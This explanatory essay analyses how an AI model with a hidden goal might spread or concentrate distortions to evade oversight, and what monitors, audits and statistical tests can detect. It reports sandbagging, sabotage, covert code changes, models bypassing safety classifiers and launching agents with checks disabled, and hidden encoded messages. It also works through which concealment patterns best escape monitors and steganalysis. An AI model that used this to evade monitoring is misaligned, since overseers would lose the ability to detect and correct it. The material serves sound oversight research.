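# Many small distortions or a few large ones: how a deceptive AI model might hide a goal, and what oversight can detect

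## What do diffuse and concentrated concealment mean?

An AI model conceals a goal when it pursues one that its developers and users did not choose and shapes its behaviour so that they do not notice. AI safety researchers study this possibility because companies now let models write code, run experiments and spend money with little human attention to each step. Oversight is meant to catch such behaviour. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which concentrates on detecting them, repairing the damage and creating incentives to avoid future ones. Roughly, a model with a hidden goal could evade oversight by doing a little harm in very many places or a lot of harm in very few.

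Suppose a company's AI purchasing assistant secretly favours one supplier. Over a year, the assistant makes 10,000 recommendations for orders of about $2,000 each and helps choose the supplier for one large contract.

The assistant might bias every recommendation by listing the favoured supplier first, describing that firm's delivery record a bit too warmly or leaving out a rival's discount, so that the company pays on average $50 too much per order. Few buyers would object to an extra $50 on a $2,000 order, but over the year's 10,000 orders the overpayment comes to $500,000. Or the assistant might handle all 10,000 orders honestly and steer only the large contract, omitting a competing bid so that the company overpays by $500,000. A reviewer who read that contract file closely could find the missing bid, but reading a hundred of the ordinary orders would reveal nothing because the assistant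 handled them honestly.

In *diffuse concealment*, a model pursues its hidden goal through small distortions spread over many outputs. In *concentrated concealment*, it makes large distortions in a few outputs and behaves honestly in the rest. The *total distortion* is the number of affected outputs multiplied by the average size of the distortion in each. Distorting 10,000 contracts by $50 each gives a total of $500,000, as does distorting one contract by $500,000. The two patterns are ends of a scale, and distorting 100 contracts by $5,000 each, which gives the same total, falls between them.

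Holding total harm fixed lets us ask whether the pattern alone makes a distortion easier to catch. The measure is crude because it assumes that harms add up. Overpayments roughly do, but a false result in the one experiment on which a company bases a safety decision does not equal the sum of many trivial errors. The measure fits best in what Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much.

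Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a version of this distinction in a February 2026 risk report. The report sorts eight routes to catastrophe by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest single action would be. One route is diffuse sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on safety research. The model would write buggy code, waste time on experiments or propose unpromising ideas. Each act is easy, but the model would need a great many of them, and its failures could be no more frequent or severe than people would expect from its work in other fields. Another route is targeted sabotage, such as tampering with a few important experiments to reverse their outcomes, which takes few actions but a lot of skill. Anthropic rated its monitoring as weak protection against the diffuse route and moderate protection against the targeted one. Against diffuse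 sandbagging, it relied mainly on evidence that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was unlikely to have such goals. The report rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Kinds of spread

The distortions described so far are in outputs. Distortion can also occur elsewhere, and the purchasing assistant example has a diffuse and a concentrated version of each case.

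| Spread over | Diffuse | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A small tilt in each of 10,000 recommendations | One steered contract |
| Time | A few extra orders for the supplier every week | The same extra orders, all in one week |
| Test items | Slightly worse answers throughout a purchasing exam | Wrong answers only on questions about overpriced bids |
| Training data | Faint praise of the supplier in thousands of documents | Open praise in a handful of documents |
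| Internal components | Many parts of the network each add a little to the preference | One small group of parts produces it |

A model can be diffuse in one row and concentrated in another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, several of which mix the two. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everybody else normally. This distorts all the feedback those researchers receive but affects almost none of the model's users. The researcher's affiliation is a *trigger*, a condition that must be present before the hidden behaviour appears. In another behaviour, the model embeds encoded messages about AI welfare in its text, but only when it believes it is generating synthetic data, the machine-written text on which developers train other models. The trigger is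 narrow, yet the messages could be scattered through a large training set.

A preference that affects every answer may still have a compact cause inside the network. *AuditBench* cites evidence that fine-tuning (further training on a limited set of examples) changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. An overseer who finds nothing odd in individual answers might therefore find something odd inside the network.

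### Concealment, bias and drift

An honest purchasing assistant would have tilts too. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes experiments in which language models chose among products that were identical except for the brand. Familiar brands won almost every time because of what the models had learned about them in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This dominance disappeared when the products differed at all in quality, and the products' own characteristics explained 82% of the variation in the choices. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short nudging messages produced large, predictable shifts in what AI agents chose. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites similar preferences among sources of news and academic papers. None of these results requires a hidden goal. Tilts can also change by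 accident, for example when a supplier rewrites its product pages or the developer updates the model.

Concealment is strategic only if the distortion also serves an end that the model pursues across different situations, and the model's behaviour depends on what it expects overseers to see. In principle, an overseer can test for this. Brand familiarity is a good explanation if the tilt disappears as soon as a rival's offer is plainly better. It is a poor one if the tilt survives a plainly better offer but shrinks when the assistant learns that an auditor will read the file. But a strategic model would also have reason to drop the tilt when the rival is plainly better, because a reviewer would notice it then, so small distortions can look just like innocent bias. A missing bid is harder to explain as innocent, although people and models do lose documents by mistake.

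Anthropic ran into this ambiguity in an exercise where it used an automated audit to look for ten odd behaviours that researchers had given a model through written instructions. The audit missed three, including a passive form of research sandbagging that Anthropic said "could be confused with ordinary capability weakness".

Outside such exercises, some models also act covertly, at least in simulations. In case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Evidence from real use is thinner. Anthropic reported that monitoring of its Mythos 5.1 model inside the company caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.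 The model did so to finish the user's task, and the monitoring found no sandbagging or long-running deception. This is decent evidence against frequent, blatant sabotage, but much weaker evidence against diffuse sandbagging, which Anthropic's own February report had expected monitoring to do little to address.

### How overseers look for a hidden goal

The most direct method is to monitor outputs. A *monitor* (a person, a program or another model) gives each output a suspicion score, and somebody investigates the outputs with high scores.

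Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Anthropic thought it fairly likely that a model that regularly sandbagged would mention this in its reasoning often enough to be caught, unless the motive and method were so obvious that the model didn't need to think about them. Overseers who simply read the reasoning would also miss anything hidden by steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking text.

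Capability tests measure what a model can do, and developers and regulators use the scores to decide which safeguards it needs. The tests work only if the model tries. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that strategic underperformance could lead a whole system of regulation to underestimate what models can do.

In an audit, people or AI agents investigate a model without knowing in advance what is wrong with it. They question it in many settings and may examine or alter its internal activity. One tool for examining that activity is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as whether the model is being deceptive, from the numbers inside the network.

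### False alarms, power, coverage and baselines

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 honest purchasing recommendations and flags 10 of them. Its *false-alarm rate* is 1%. If it then reads 100 files from which the assistant has dropped a competing bid and flags 90, its *power* against that distortion is 90%. Power depends on the size of the distortion. The same monitor might flag 12 of 1,000 recommendations with the $50 tilt, a power of 1.2%, which is barely above its false-alarm rate.

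An acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how often the test runs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistic to flag unusual patterns of answers on a safety test, with a cutoff that allows a 10% false-alarm rate. That may be tolerable for a test that is run once per model and followed up with other tests. A monitor with the same rate, checking each of the assistant's 10,000 orders, would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

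*Coverage* is the share of a model's behaviour that anyone examines. If the monitor reads a random tenth of the assistant's work, there is a 10% chance that the sample includes the steered contract. The monitor flags the contract 90% of the time when it reads it, so the overseer catches it 9% of the time. Low coverage does little to hide the 10,000 tilted orders, since 1,000 of them are in the sample. Those 1,000 produce about 12 flags, compared with about 10 from an honest assistant, and an honest assistant would produce 12 or more by chance roughly three times in ten. With these numbers the overseer probably misses both patterns, the contract because coverage is low and the tilt because power is low.

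The 10% is realistic. In February 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitor of its staff's coding sessions covered at least 10% of most users' prompts, and the company had no comparable monitoring of outside customers. Coverage can also mean the share of *situations* that someone examines. Anthropic judged that its researchers' study of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity would probably have caught a misaligned goal active in many contexts, but probably not one that stayed inactive in the contexts they studied.

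All of this requires a *baseline*, an estimate of how an honest model would score. If five comparable suppliers compete, each might be expected to win 20% of the recommendations, but brand familiarity could lift the favoured supplier to 24% without any hidden goal. An overseer who uses 20% as the baseline would then accuse an honest assistant. A baseline taken from last year's records may include bias that was already present. The large contract also needs an estimate of what it should have cost, and there may be few similar contracts to compare it with.

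Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty in its own research. Because fields of research differ so much in difficulty and equipment, the company was not confident that it could detect sandbagging from unusually poor results in some of them. Even a purpose-built comparison can have flawed baselines. When Anthropic reviewed four subtly misaligned models alongside four baseline models, it found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, but it also found milder problems in all four baselines, caused by how it had trained those baselines.

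### Model organisms

To calculate a test's power, researchers must know which models have a hidden goal, and nobody knows this about an ordinary model. Researchers therefore make *model organisms*, models to which they deliberately give a known flaw. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for other animals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, pairs each of its organisms with a set of prompts and a yes-or-no measure of misbehaviour, so that researchers can measure a training method's effect by counting cases of misbehaviour.

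For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model either on conversations that demonstrate a behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it, then trained it further not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. The success rate estimates power, the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present. *AuditBench* gives no false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator always had to offer ten guesses.

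Another Anthropic exercise included two benign models alongside three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. With so few models, a method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. No one had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, either.

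Researchers disagree about how far such results carry over to models that nobody has tampered with, and the results depend considerably on how the behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares model organisms that show the same behaviour equally often, and finds that the training objective still substantially changes how easily the behaviour can be read from the model's internals.

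Part of the reason is collateral damage from training. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined organisms that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. They kept 85.7% of the original model's score for general conversation but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Across another 19 organisms, an interpretability tool called the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So a tool may fail on an organism because training has damaged it.

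Model organisms can also make hidden goals look easier to detect than they would be in a naturally misaligned model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 organisms and found that planting a behaviour left traces in their internal activity, a clue that a naturally misaligned model might not give an auditor. Organisms are therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same target and for demonstrating that a method can miss a certain kind of goal. They cannot show how common hidden goals are. They may especially overstate how well an overseer can detect diffuse concealment, since Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that a behaviour planted on purpose is easier to find than one that emerges "more diffusely" in training.

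## If the total distortion is the same, which pattern is easier to detect?

A simple statistical model gives a more general idea of what to expect than experiments with model organisms, which measure how well a test works against particular planted behaviours. If the overseer reads every output and knows exactly how an honest model would score, concentrated concealment is far easier to detect than diffuse concealment with the same total distortion. The difference shrinks quickly when the overseer reads only a sample. A small error in the estimate of how an honest model would score can make diffuse concealment impossible to detect.

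### The sum and the largest score

Suppose a monitor gives each of n outputs an independent suspicion score. An honest model's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about one honest output in 44 scores above 2 and one in 32,000 scores above 4. A model with a hidden goal distorts a share e of its outputs, and each distortion raises that output's score by m, so the total distortion is n × e × m. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses this kind of statistical model for other uses, such as noticing a bioweapon attack while only a few places report slightly unusual symptoms.

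The simplest pooled test adds up all the scores. The variances of independent scores add, so the sum of n honest scores has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. Dividing the sum by √n gives a standardised sum, which for an honest model again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Distortion adds n × e × m to the raw sum, so it adds √n × e × m to the standardised sum, which is the total distortion divided by √n. For a given total, it makes no difference to this test whether the model distorted every output a little or one output enormously.

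The simplest single-item test raises an alarm if any score passes a threshold. The threshold has to rise with the number of outputs, n, because the largest of many honest scores will be high by luck. The chance that an honest score exceeds a high value x is very roughly exp(−x²/2), so among n honest scores about n × exp(−x²/2) will exceed it. This number falls to 1 when x = √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 outputs the formula gives 4.3, and the exact threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 4.41.

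With 10,000 outputs and a total distortion of 100, the standardised sum rises by 100/√10,000 = 1, whatever the pattern. A sum test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the standardised sum exceeds 1.645, so its power is the chance that a standard normal score exceeds 1.645 − 1 = 0.645, or 26%. The power of the single-item test depends heavily on the pattern.

| Outputs distorted | Shift in each | Power of sum test | Power of single-item test |
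|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 26% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 26% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 26% | 8% |
| 50 | 2 | 26% | 36% |
| 20 | 5 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 26% | over 99.9% |

When the model shifts 20 outputs by 5, each has a 72% chance of exceeding the single-item test's threshold, and the chance that all 20 stay below it is less than one in 100 billion. When the model shifts every output by 0.01, the single-item test is almost useless. The sum test does better, and its 26% detection rate is the highest an overseer can achieve, because the sum contains all the relevant information about a uniform shift. Concentrating the distortion doesn't help the overseer much unless the shifts come close to the most extreme honest scores. With 100 outputs shifted by 1, the single-item test is still weaker than the sum test, because honest outputs often score that high.

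We can also compare the patterns by the total distortion that gives the overseer an even chance of an alarm, using the better of the two tests. That total is about 4.3 if the model puts it all in one output, 51 if it uses 20 outputs, and 164 if it uses all 10,000. The last figure grows with √n, a relationship that researchers on hidden messages call the square root law. With a million outputs it would be 1,645, so the model could add ten times as much distortion in total at the same risk of an alarm, but only a tenth as much per output.

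If the model keeps shifting each output by the same amount, the distortion becomes easier to detect as the overseer collects more outputs. With a shift of 0.01 in every output, the sum test reaches 95% power at about 108,000 outputs.

### Reading only a sample

Few overseers examine every output. If reviewers read a random 100 of the 10,000 outputs (1%), they have a 99% chance of missing any given one of the 20 badly distorted outputs. They miss all 20 with probability 0.99^20, or 82%, so they see at least one about 18% of the time. If the model instead commits a single large act, they see it 1% of the time.

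Sampling also weakens the sum test. If reviewers read a share c of the outputs, the shift in the standardised sum is multiplied by √c, because the total distortion in the sample falls in proportion to c but the noise falls only in proportion to √c. At 1% coverage, the shift from the uniform tilt falls from 1 to 0.1. The table gives the chance of an alarm at each level of coverage, using the sum test for the uniform tilt and the single-item test for the other patterns. An honest model would cause an alarm 5% of the time in every case.

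| Outputs read | All 10,000 shifted by 0.01 | 20 shifted by 5 | 1 shifted by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 85% | 14% |
| 1% | 6% | 22% | 6% |

At 1% coverage, the two extremes are equally well hidden, and the overseer learns almost nothing about either. The 20 large distortions are the easiest to find because each is big enough to recognise and there are enough of them for the overseer to come across one. At 10% coverage, the large distortions are still likely to be detected, but a model that acts only once usually escapes detection. Anthropic reported roughly this level as the minimum coverage for most users of its internal coding monitor.

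These figures assume that reviewers choose at random. A company that always reads its largest contracts would be much more likely to catch a steered contract, but no more likely to catch a tilt in routine orders. Random sampling is also a poor way to look for a goal that needs a rare trigger, since an auditor might be able to produce the trigger on purpose.

### Patterns between the extremes

An overseer who doesn't know the pattern in advance would like a test that works for many patterns. The best-known candidate comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey, which *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) retells. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing the collection as a whole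 by taking the share of tests that came out significant, subtracting the share expected by chance, and dividing by the standard deviation of that share. A result of 2 or more would suggest that some of the effects are real, and the young scientist's result is −0.43.

Tukey called this *higher criticism*. Donoho and Jin's version uses every significance level instead of just 5%. The overseer converts each suspicion score into a p-value, the chance that an honest output would score at least that high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For each p-value in the list, the overseer takes the share of outputs with p-values at or below it, subtracts the share expected from an honest model, and divides the difference by its standard deviation. The test statistic is the largest result, usually taken over the most suspicious half of the outputs.

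Donoho and Jin tried this in 2004 on a simulated case with a million scores, of which they shifted 1,000 by about 2.04. That is too little to push many scores beyond the honest extremes. A sum test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have 65% power here, and a single-item test 43%. An honest model produces about 32 scores above 4, give or take 5.6, and the 1,000 distorted outputs add about 25, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. At a cut-off of 2, the distorted outputs add nearly 500, but honest outputs already supply 22,750, so the excess is only 3.3 standard deviations. The best cut-off is about twice the size of the shift, where scores of both kinds are rare but honest ones become rarer faster as the cut-off rises. Higher criticism searches for that cut-off automatically. The search requires a higher alarm threshold, roughly 3.3 at this sample size in a version that skips the very smallest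 p-values, but the test would still raise an alarm in at least about four cases out of five.

The adjustment for tiny p-values matters because a single honest score that happens to have a tiny p-value can make the original statistic very large. In simulations with 1,000 scores, Donoho and Jin found that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 30 for the original statistic, compared with 5 for the adjusted one.

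The *detection boundary* marks how small a distortion can be before every test fails. We can write the share of distorted outputs as e = n^−β and the shift as m = √(2r log n). A larger β means fewer distorted outputs. With n = 10,000, all outputs are distorted when β is 0, 100 when it is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.75. When r = 1, the shift equals the approximate single-item threshold. As n grows, an ideal test that knows e and m becomes almost perfect on one side of the boundary and no better than guessing on the other.

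| β | Distorted outputs out of 10,000 | Condition for detection | Simple tests that reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | More than 100 | √n × e × m grows without limit | Sum, higher criticism |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 10 to 100 | r > β − 1/2 | Higher criticism |
| 3/4 to 1 | Fewer than 10 | r > (1 − √(1 − β))² | Single-item, higher criticism |

The top row is the dense regime and the other two are sparse. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) shows that tests based on averages are as good as any in the dense regime but "grossly suboptimal" in the sparse one. The dense condition is the same quantity that moves the sum test, so once a model distorts many more than √n outputs, total distortion determines how easy the pattern is to detect. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reports that higher criticism reaches the boundary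 in the dense regime too. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) found the same division in a regression problem, with a pooled test best for dense effects, a single-item approach best for very sparse ones, and higher criticism effective throughout the sparse range. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derived a boundary for a much wider class of distributions than the normal, and higher criticism reaches that one as well.

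These theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, and near the boundary they can be a poor guide even when n is very large. For β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is on the detectable side, Donoho and Jin calculated that even ten billion scores would give an expected excess of only 2.3 standard deviations, while an honest model's largest excess is typically about 2.5. Higher criticism is also nearly useless for detecting a uniform shift of 0.01 across 10,000 outputs, because the expected excess is at most 0.8 standard deviations and the threshold is above 3. An overseer worried about both patterns should run a sum test as well as higher criticism. Allowing each test a 2.5% false-alarm rate keeps the total at 5% or less but lowers the sum test's power from 26% to 17%.

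In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) used higher criticism to look for a few human sentences in articles otherwise written by a language model. They scored each sentence by how improbable its words were according to a second language model, then combined the scores. The method had some power when only 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article were human, and it was more accurate than using only the most unusual sentence. For heavier editing they suggest Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values and suits many faint effects.

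Their results also show how noisy the test is on real text. A human editor changed between 10% and 29% of the sentences in 18 biographies written by ChatGPT. Every edited biography scored higher than its original, but even with the better of two scoring models, the test flagged only 12 of the edited versions at the 5% level. It also flagged three of the 18 originals, when about one would be expected by chance.

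Watermarks show why relying on the sum alone can fail. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer puts into a model's word choices so that anyone with a secret key can recognise the text later. Detectors commonly add up a score for every token (a word or part of one), which works well until somebody edits the text and leaves the pattern in only some tokens. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, measured how much edits weakened detection in passages of 400 tokens. Replacing a random 5% of tokens with synonyms cut detection power from 87.8% to 64.7%, and replacing the 5% that carried the strongest signal cut it to 30.2%. They proved that tests based on sums generally cannot reach the detection boundary for edited text, but that a test related to higher criticism can. The second experiment also shows that the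 word "diffuse" can mislead, because the watermark was nominally in every token but a few tokens held much of the evidence.

A monitor may learn much more from a long report than from a one-line answer. In *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, Chan (2023) shows that when items differ in how informative they are, higher criticism is no longer optimal unless it can leave out the less informative ones.

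### When the baseline is slightly wrong

Everything so far assumes that the overseer knows how an honest model would score. Suppose the overseer believes that honest scores average 0, but they actually average 0.01, perhaps because the developer updated the monitor or because this year's orders are slightly odder than last year's. Each honest score then comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that tilts every output by 0.01 when the true baseline is 0 produces exactly the same distribution, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two situations.

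The mistaken baseline causes more false alarms as the amount of data grows. With 10,000 outputs, it raises the sum test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 26%. With a million, the standardised sum for an honest model is 10 standard deviations too high, so the overseer accuses the model practically every time.

A careful overseer might allow for an honest average anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, and raise the threshold enough to keep false alarms at 5% even in the worst case. The new threshold for the standardised sum is 1.645 + 0.01 × √n. If the true baseline is 0, a uniform tilt of 0.01 moves the sum by 0.01 × √n, which only offsets the rise in the threshold, so the power is 5% for every n. For any smaller tilt, power falls towards zero as n grows. Engineers who look for weak radio signals in noise of uncertain strength call this kind of limit an SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall. The total distortion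 a model can hide by spreading it over many outputs grows with √n when the baseline is perfectly known, but with n itself when the baseline is uncertain, from about 100 over 10,000 outputs to 10,000 over a million.

The overseer could estimate the baseline from a trusted honest model's outputs on 10,000 similar tasks, with a random error of about 0.01. Allowing for this error reduces the sum test's power from 26% to 17%, and collecting more reference outputs would recover most of the loss. But more outputs would not remove a systematic difference between the trusted model and an honest version of the suspect, which could have an innocent cause such as different training or a different mix of tasks.

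Detection of concentrated concealment is much less sensitive to this problem. An error of 0.01 in the baseline moves the single-item threshold from 4.41 to 4.42. A model that distorts only a few outputs also leaves thousands of honest ones from which to estimate the baseline. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) shows when this is possible for normal scores with unknown shifts. If the model distorts no more than √n outputs (100 out of 10,000), the overseer can estimate the honest average with an error of about 1/√n, as accurately as if every output were honest. The error grows with the number of distorted outputs. As this number approaches half of the total, the estimate stops converging on the truth, and beyond half, the scores alone do not determine the honest average. A fully diffuse model distorts every output, so the overseer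 has no honest ones from which to estimate the baseline.

Some sensible statistical practices would therefore erase the diffuse signal entirely. When Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene-activity data in their 2015 review, they first subtracted the average of the observed scores and divided by their standard deviation, because the textbook baseline often fits such data badly. This is reasonable if only a few genes matter, but an overseer who did the same with a uniformly tilted model would subtract out the tilt.

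The assumed spread of the honest scores can be wrong as well as their assumed average, and an error in the spread hurts the single-item test more than the sum test. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) describes gene data in which the estimated baseline had a mean of 0.01 but a standard deviation of 1.33 instead of 1. If suspicion scores behaved like that, about four or five honest outputs in 10,000 would pass the threshold of 4.41, and the single-item test would flag nearly every honest model. The wider spread alone would raise the sum test's false-alarm rate only to 11%, though adding the error of 0.01 in the average would raise it to 31%. An error in the spread is easier to fix. Kotekal and Gao show that if the model distorts fewer than half of its outputs, the honest spread, unlike the honest average, can be estimated more and more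 accurately as data accumulate. With the threshold corrected to 5.9, the single-item test would still have a more than 99% chance of detecting the pattern of 20 outputs shifted by 5.

The overseer doesn't even need to know the shape of the honest distribution. Arias-Castro and Wang assume only that honest scores are symmetric around zero, so that high and low scores of the same size are equally common. Their test ranks the scores by size, ignoring the sign, and checks whether the largest ones are positive more often than symmetry would predict. It matches the detection boundary for normal scores without assuming normality, though the overseer must still know where zero is.

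### Correlation, tails and the scale of the scores

Correlation between scores can have the same effect as a wrong baseline. Kotekal and Gao give an example in which one common factor pushes all the scores up or down together, which for an overseer could be a monitor that is a bit stricter in one month than the next. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.0001, the scores of 10,000 honest outputs shift together by about 0.01, and the sum test's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12%. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 43%. Correlation this weak barely affects the single-item test. Higher criticism works reasonably well when neighbouring items are correlated, as Kashtan and Kipnis point out for sentences in an article, but that is a milder problem than a factor that affects every score.

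Large distortions are conspicuous because the distribution of honest scores has thin tails. If honest scores followed a double exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, extreme honest scores would be more common, and the single-item threshold would rise from 4.4 to 8.1. The single-item test's power against the 20 outputs shifted by 5 would then fall to 16%, while the sum test's power would remain 26%.

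The ranking also assumes that suspicion rises in proportion to distortion. If it rose with the square, scaled so that a distortion of 5 still added 5 to the score, a distortion of 0.01 would add only 0.00002, and the uniform tilt would have almost no effect on the sum. If it rose with the square root, scaled the same way, the tilt would add 0.22 to every score and move the standardised sum by 22. Real monitors might behave in either way. A reviewer may ignore a slightly warm description, and a scoring scale with a maximum cannot distinguish a bad act from a catastrophic one if both reach the maximum.

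The purchasing assistant's monitor flags 1% of honest recommendations, 1.2% of those with a $50 tilt and 90% of files with a missing bid. In the normal model, the tilt shifts the score by 0.07 and the missing bid shifts it by 3.6. The steered contract therefore costs 10,000 times as much as one tilted order but shifts the monitor's score only about 50 times as much. A single-item test over the whole year's work, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise an alarm about the contract only 25% of the time. The tilted orders would move the standardised sum of the scores by about 7, so a sum test would detect them almost every time. Counting flags would be a much weaker test, with about 120 flags instead of 100, because a flag does not record how high the score was. The small overcharges are thus easier to detect if the baseline is exact, but if the baseline is 0.07 too low, an honest assistant would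 produce the same sum.

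## Is a hidden message safer in many images or in a few?

Steganography researchers can compare the two patterns on real data, because they can hide a message of any size in photographs and measure how often a detector finds it. The comparison goes back to Andrew Ker's 2006 paper *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*. Ker imagined a criminal who owns a large collection of innocent pictures and wants to hide information in them. He found that in many situations it would be safer for the criminal to fill a few pictures completely and leave the rest alone than to follow the intuitive plan of putting a tiny piece in every picture.

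### The set-up

The collection holds N images of equal capacity, and the message would fill a share B of their total capacity. The sender picks a share r of the images at random and fills each to a share p of its capacity, so r × p = B. In diffuse concealment, the sender spreads the message across every image (r = 1, p = B). In concentrated concealment, the sender fills each chosen image completely (p = 1, r = B). With 1,000 images and B = 1%, diffuse concealment would use 1% of each image's capacity, and concentrated concealment would fill ten images.

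The *warden*, the field's name for whoever looks for hidden messages, has a detector that estimates how full of hidden data each image is. The estimates are imperfect, so a clean image might score 0.02 or −0.01. Ker assumed that the errors are symmetric around zero and that a load of p raises any image's estimate by p. The warden must combine the N estimates into one verdict on whether the collection contains any message. To compare tests, Ker set each one to detect half of the collections that contain a message, then calculated how often it would wrongly flag a collection that contains none.

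### Three pooled tests

The sign test counts how many images have a positive estimate. A clean collection of 1,000 should have about 500, with a standard deviation of 16. For illustration, Ker used errors that follow a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.01, a bell-shaped curve with far more extreme values than the normal one. With a 1% load in every image, 79% of the estimates would be positive, an excess of 18 standard deviations. If the sender fills ten images instead, nearly all ten have positive estimates, but about five would have had them anyway, so the count rises by about five, or 0.3 standard deviations. Concentrating the message is much safer against this test because a full image adds no more to the count than a slightly loaded one with a positive estimate.

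How the sender spreads the message across images makes no difference to a test that averages the estimates, because the average always rises by r × p, which equals B. Similarly, when scores were normal, the power of the sum test depended only on total distortion.

The third test uses a likelihood ratio. The warden finds the values of r and p that best explain the estimates, then calculates how much more probable the estimates are under those values than under a clean collection. The safer pattern depends on the size of the message. If the sender spreads it over every image, the warden's evidence grows with the square of B. If the sender fills images completely, the evidence grows roughly in proportion to B, because each full image adds about the same amount. Spreading therefore produces less evidence, and is safer, only for very small messages. With the illustrative errors, concentration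 becomes safer above about 0.14% of total capacity, or 1.4 full images in every 1,000.

Ker proved that spreading the message thinly over as many images as possible is best in the limit of very small messages, and calculated the results for larger messages numerically. He found no case where an intermediate spread was best. As the message grows, the sender's best choice jumps from spreading it over as many images as possible to concentrating it in as few as possible.

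### The experiment

Ker tested this on 14,000 greyscale photographs from a commercial CD of stock pictures. He hid messages by replacing the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness, a crude technique that was already easy to detect when an image carried a lot of hidden data. The batches ranged from 10 to 4,000 images, and the messages filled 1%, 0.3% or 0.1% of the total capacity. For each batch size, he drew 10,000 batches with no hidden message. For each message size, he tried up to 11 ways of spreading the message and used 1,000 batches to test each one. In total, the experiment took tens of millions of hiding and detection runs.

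The results mostly matched the theory. The sign test worked well against thin spreading and badly against everything else. Averaging was generally the best test at these batch sizes, although the likelihood-ratio test seemed likely to overtake it in larger batches. Concentrating the message was safest for the sender against the likelihood-ratio test. Thin spreading was becoming competitive at the smallest message size, but Ker couldn't test smaller messages because detecting them would have required more photographs than he had. Some reported false-alarm rates are as low as one in 100 million, but Ker used 10,000 clean batches, so rates below one in 10,000 depend on the curves he fitted to the data.

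### Why the normal model gives a different ranking

When scores were normally distributed and the baseline was known, a single very large distortion was the easiest pattern to detect. Ker's results differ because his detector's errors had heavy tails and because an image can hold only a limited amount of hidden data.

The errors on the clean photographs fitted a t-distribution with 1.61 degrees of freedom and a scale of just under 0.01, so filling an image completely raises its estimate by about 100 times the scale of the errors. Under the fitted curve, about one clean photograph in 5,000 scores that high by chance, whereas practically none would if the errors were normal. A clean collection of 4,000 therefore has a better than even chance of containing at least one. If the fitted curve holds that far out, a single-item test on 4,000 images with a 5% false-alarm rate would need a threshold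 more than five times an image's capacity. Even a completely full image would cross that threshold only if it also had a large chance error.

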